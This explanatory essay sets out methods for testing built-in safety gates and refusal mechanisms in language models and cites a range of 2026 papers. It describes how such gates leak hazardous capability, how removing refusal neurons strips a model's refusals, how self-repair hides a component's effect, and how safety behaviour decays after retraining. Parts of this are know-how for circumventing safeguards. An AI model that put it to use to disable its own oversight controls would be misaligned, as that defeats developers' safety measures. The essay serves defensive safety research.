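If a network or a detector sets the switch, the developer needs to know how often it does so on inputs it hasn't seen. *Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) describes a gate that failed without any visible error. The model was a transformer with 25.7 million parameters that answered questions about cause and effect and tended to follow misleading correlations. A detector was supposed to turn on a correction when this happened, and it had passed its calibration check. On new problems, it fired on about 7% of the answers that needed no correction and on none of the 2,400 that did, so the gated model behaved exactly like the original on every case the gate was meant to correct.

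Testing a switch requires labelled examples of problems where it should fire and problems where it should not. The switch fails the test if it fires equally often on both kinds, or more often on the second. Someone who tested only ordinary problems could see the switch fire sometimes and might assume it worked.

### Sweeping the setting

The next check is to set the gate by hand to a series of values and measure behaviour at each one. Several values should be close to zero, because a gate before a normalisation has nearly all its effect there. If behaviour stays the same at every value, the gate has no effect, and if it jumps suddenly, intermediate readings can't be trusted. The switch also fails if performance on harmless text falls as fast as performance on hazardous text.

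Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that an ordinary ablation test measures a single point on such a curve, and the researcher doesn't control which one. They studied the one or two neurons that carry just over half of a language model's judgement of whether a statement is true. Setting such a neuron to zero, or to its average, removed a different share of its signal on each prompt. So they varied the signal in measured steps, from its normal value to the value it would have for the opposite answer. The contributions of most later components changed linearly with the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect). The response levelled off beyond full reversal, so a curve measured in the normal range can't be extended to extreme settings.

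A curve can also move in the right direction but fall short of the target. Xun removed the faulty detector and applied a correction to every input. The model's pull towards the wrong answer fell from 0.382 to 0.311 at half strength and to 0.264 at full strength, but the target set in advance was 0.08.

### Necessity, sufficiency and random controls

*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026), a study of how models reason in different languages, defines a set of internal features as sufficient if activating it produces the effect, necessary if suppressing it removes the effect, and specific if matched random changes do neither. These definitions also apply to switches. A refusal gate would be necessary if forcing it off stopped the model from refusing hazardous requests, and sufficient if forcing it on made the model refuse harmless ones.

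The random controls matter because any large enough change to a network will alter its behaviour. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) looked for the attention heads that make a language model sensitive to shortcuts in physics questions. Knocking out four heads had an effect of 1.87 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.02 for equally large random changes in the same place and 0.37 for a control at a different layer. The heads were clearly involved, but they failed the sufficiency test, which means a safety gate with the same result could block a behaviour without being able to bring it about.

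A switch can also pass both tests and still have little effect. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) searched three models for the components that turn the detection of a sensitive request into a refusal. In Qwen3-8B, the best candidate was an attention head in a middle layer. Replacing its activity on 120 sensitive prompts with its activity on matched harmless ones closed 1.13% of the gap between the two sets, and the reverse swap produced 0.34% of it. None of 10,000 random reshufflings of the data gave a joint result as large, so the effect was real but tiny. In Phi-4-mini, removing the corresponding head left refusals at 30 out of 30, while intervening on 26 heads across many layers lowered them to 18. The developer of a built-in switch should therefore decide before testing how large an effect counts as a pass, and measure it on the model's actual answers.

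Setting a component to zero is also a problem if that value never occurred in training. A gate trained in both positions, as GRAM's was, can be tested in both without this problem. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) lists the problem as a limitation of its work and ranks evidence on five levels, from correlation up to a proven role in the mechanism. Its experiments beat matched random controls on new data, but a specificity test gave inconsistent results on GPT-2, so the paper claims only the third level, an intervention effect, for that model.

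### Holding the switch closed

The developer can check for a bypass by forcing the gate to exactly zero on every input and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. The result should be compared with that of a model that never trained on the hazardous text, because even that model will get some answers right by guessing. The switch fails if the model with the closed gate does clearly better than this baseline. Brief fine-tuning of both models, as in the GRAM tests, can reveal knowledge that a plain test misses.

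The numbers in this example are invented. A developer tests a model on multiple-choice questions about pathogens. The gate's average value on these questions is 0.05, so the developer logs the gate as closed.

| Condition | Correct answers (invented) |
|---|---|
| Gate forced fully open | 80% |
| Gate as trained, at 0.05 | 74% |
| Gate forced to exactly 0 | 55% |
| A different branch of similar size forced to 0 | 79% |
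| Model that never saw the hazardous text | 30% |

Hazardous text added 50 percentage points to the score, and the "closed" gate removes only 6 of them. Forcing the gate to zero removes another 19, which had leaked through because the branch's output was so large (this is the gate with an effective strength of 0.5). The remaining 25 points don't depend on the branch, so they must come from other parts of the network. The random control shows that the branch does matter for these questions, so the developer has built a working gate on half of the capability.

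The leak is easy to repair by rounding small gate values to zero. Fixing the bypass requires new training, for example with masked gradients. The developer should also test the model on ordinary questions, because a model too damaged to write sensible text would score badly on pathogen questions too.

### Self-repair

Closing a gate can change what later layers do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers from a language model with 7 billion parameters while it completed factual statements. When they removed a layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score for the predicted word, an effect called self-repair. Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

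*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how backup attention heads compensate for removed ones in GPT-2 small, an early language model. In a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model predicts "Mary" as the recipient. Three attention heads contribute much of this prediction, and the right name scores on average 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing all three heads lowers that margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

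Self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a removed component, can make a switch look weaker or stronger than it is. A developer who removes a refusal gate and still sees refusals might conclude that the gate did nothing, even though it produced the refusals until it was removed. A developer who estimates the gate's importance from its direct contribution to the final scores, without rerunning the network, might overestimate it, because the estimate leaves out what later layers would restore.

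Researchers disagree about the cause. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair across many models, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes overcorrected. They attribute perhaps 30% of it to normalisation, because removing a component usually shrinks the residual stream and the next normalisation then amplifies what is left. They doubt that any single mechanism explains the rest.

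Ahmad and colleagues think that one does. In their account, some later components always push against the signal, and this push stops when the signal is removed, so no backup needs to switch on. For example, if a gate adds 1 to a score and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the gate lowers the score by only 0.3. Of 81 later components they tested, 52 pushed against the signal in proportion to its strength and 16 reinforced it. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. Their main evidence comes from true-or-false questions, so the two accounts may partly describe different cases.

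Either way, a developer can search for the components that compensate. Gong and colleagues measure each component's effect in the intact model and again after removing the main components, then rank components by how much their effect grows. This ranking placed a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed three wrong heads that caused comparable damage, the figure fell to 40%. Nobody appears to have used this search on a safety gate, but in the invented example it could show which components supply the remaining 25 points.

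### After further training

A switch that passes every check can stop working when developers train the model again. For instance, routers can drift during reinforcement learning and send requests to different experts.

Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, studied two models trained to reason at length before answering, which gave harmful answers to 33% and 45% of the requests in one test set. Adding examples of refusals to the prompt roughly halved both rates, which suggests that the models could still refuse. Removing neurons that mattered for reasoning but not for safety data also clearly reduced harmful answers, while removing a random 20% of neurons made no difference. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning training had left the safety mechanism in place, but that harmful requests now set off reasoning instead.

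Two points weaken this conclusion. A model that has lost part of its reasoning may also be worse at writing a detailed harmful answer, which would lower the rate even if pruning revived no mechanism. Li and colleagues also mention that this family of models did not start from safety-trained ones, so it is unclear what original mechanism pruning would have revived. Their repair trains small adapters to make the model's internal activity on harmful prompts resemble that of the pruned model, while a second loss preserves its activity on reasoning tasks. They report that this improves safety and keeps reasoning intact.

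A built-in switch makes this kind of failure easier to diagnose. If the switch no longer fires after further training, the developer can force it on by hand. If the behaviour returns, only the detector has failed, and retraining it may be enough. If it doesn't, the rest of the network no longer responds to the switch.

Safety behaviour can also fade through ordinary forgetting, in which training on a new task changes parameters an old one depended on. In an informal experiment, a tiny transformer was trained to refuse certain inputs and then trained on an unrelated task. In three nearly identical runs, refusal collapsed after 210, 300 and 2,000 steps, but the margin between the scores for refusing and complying shrank smoothly from early on in all three. A model that always picks the higher-scoring response refuses just as reliably with a margin of 0.1 as with one of 10, so its refusal rate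 doesn't show that the margin is shrinking. This is weak evidence about large models, but logging the margin takes little effort. A margin that keeps shrinking counts as a failure even while the model still refuses everything it should.

### One switch or many neurons?

A single switch is easy to read, sweep and test, but it is a single point of failure because anyone who can edit the weights has only one thing to disable. Two methods from 2026 instead train models to keep refusing even after they lose the neurons that contribute most to refusal.

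Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, fit a simple classifier to each layer to find the 5% of neurons that best separate harmful from harmless requests. They then fine-tune the model with three losses on harmful requests:

L = refusal loss + refusal loss with those neurons set to zero + KL divergence between the two outputs

The neurons set to zero get no gradient from the middle term, so the remaining neurons have to learn to produce refusals. Every 200 steps, the method identifies the most important neurons again and disables the new set.

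Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, select the neurons once, before training. Their objective is

L = 5 × refusal loss with the neurons set to zero + 0.5 × KL divergence on harmless answers

where the second term compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, to stop it from refusing everything. It needs only about 600 pairs of harmful and harmless examples.

The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models answered after testers removed their safety neurons. The last column gives accuracy on a sentiment task for NeuronGuard and on school mathematics for Mask2Shield. The tests also differ, so the rows don't show which method is better.

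| Method and model | Harmful answers after removal: before → after training | Ordinary task: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| NeuronGuard, Llama-3.1-8B | 89% → 4% | 93% → 92% |
| NeuronGuard, Qwen2.5-7B | 83% → 2% | 92% → 89% |
| Mask2Shield, Qwen2.5-7B | 89% → 11% | 74% → 79% |
| Mask2Shield, Phi-4 | 87% → 0.3% | 90% → 88% |
| Mask2Shield, Gemma-7B | 67% → 10% | 33% → 26% |

For Mask2Shield, the testers identified the safety neurons again after training, so a model couldn't pass just by protecting the original set. Across all ten models, successful removals fell from 80–279 out of 313 requests to 1–44. For NeuronGuard, repeating the search for neurons during training seems to matter. When Gao and colleagues chose the neurons only once, harmful answers on the Llama model rose from 4% to 29%.

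Gao and colleagues also prove that their method lowers an upper bound on the success of such attacks. The proof assumes that an attacker's chance of exploiting one safety neuron is independent of the chance of exploiting any other, which is doubtful for neurons that carry the same signal. Ying and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't retrain the model, so one can learn little about fine-tuning from their results. Both methods protect the model's ability to refuse but leave its hazardous knowledge in place.

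Spreading safety across the network also reverses how test results should be interpreted. Removing a small group of neurons from such a model should change almost nothing, whereas closing a single switch should change a great deal. Without a switch, the developer has no single part whose value can be read, and a vetted laboratory has no control it can turn on. A developer who wants both distributed safety and a separate control could use this kind of refusal training in the general network and put a removable module beside it, though neither paper tests that combination.

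### Switches that nobody trains

Some switches avoid the problems of training because engineers fix their behaviour in advance. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small security blocks into every AI chip. Each block controls some essential operation, such as routing data, and keeps its own usage allowance:

1. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on.
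2. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser.
3. The authoriser returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number, and the block adds to its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the block stops working.

The chip therefore stops unless someone keeps renewing its permission, so nobody has to get an "off" signal to a stolen chip. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100.

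This design combines redundancy with easy testing, which is hard to do inside a neural network. Every block follows the same written rule, so engineers can check it against the circuit diagram. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip, and further training of a model can't change any of them. But the design is still a proposal, and it works on whole chips, so it could stop a model from running but couldn't turn off only the model's knowledge of pathogens.

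It also has a single point of failure outside the chip, the authoriser's signing keys. Anyone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy would disable the chips permanently. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign each licence, using different keys for different batches of chips, and storing backups in several places.
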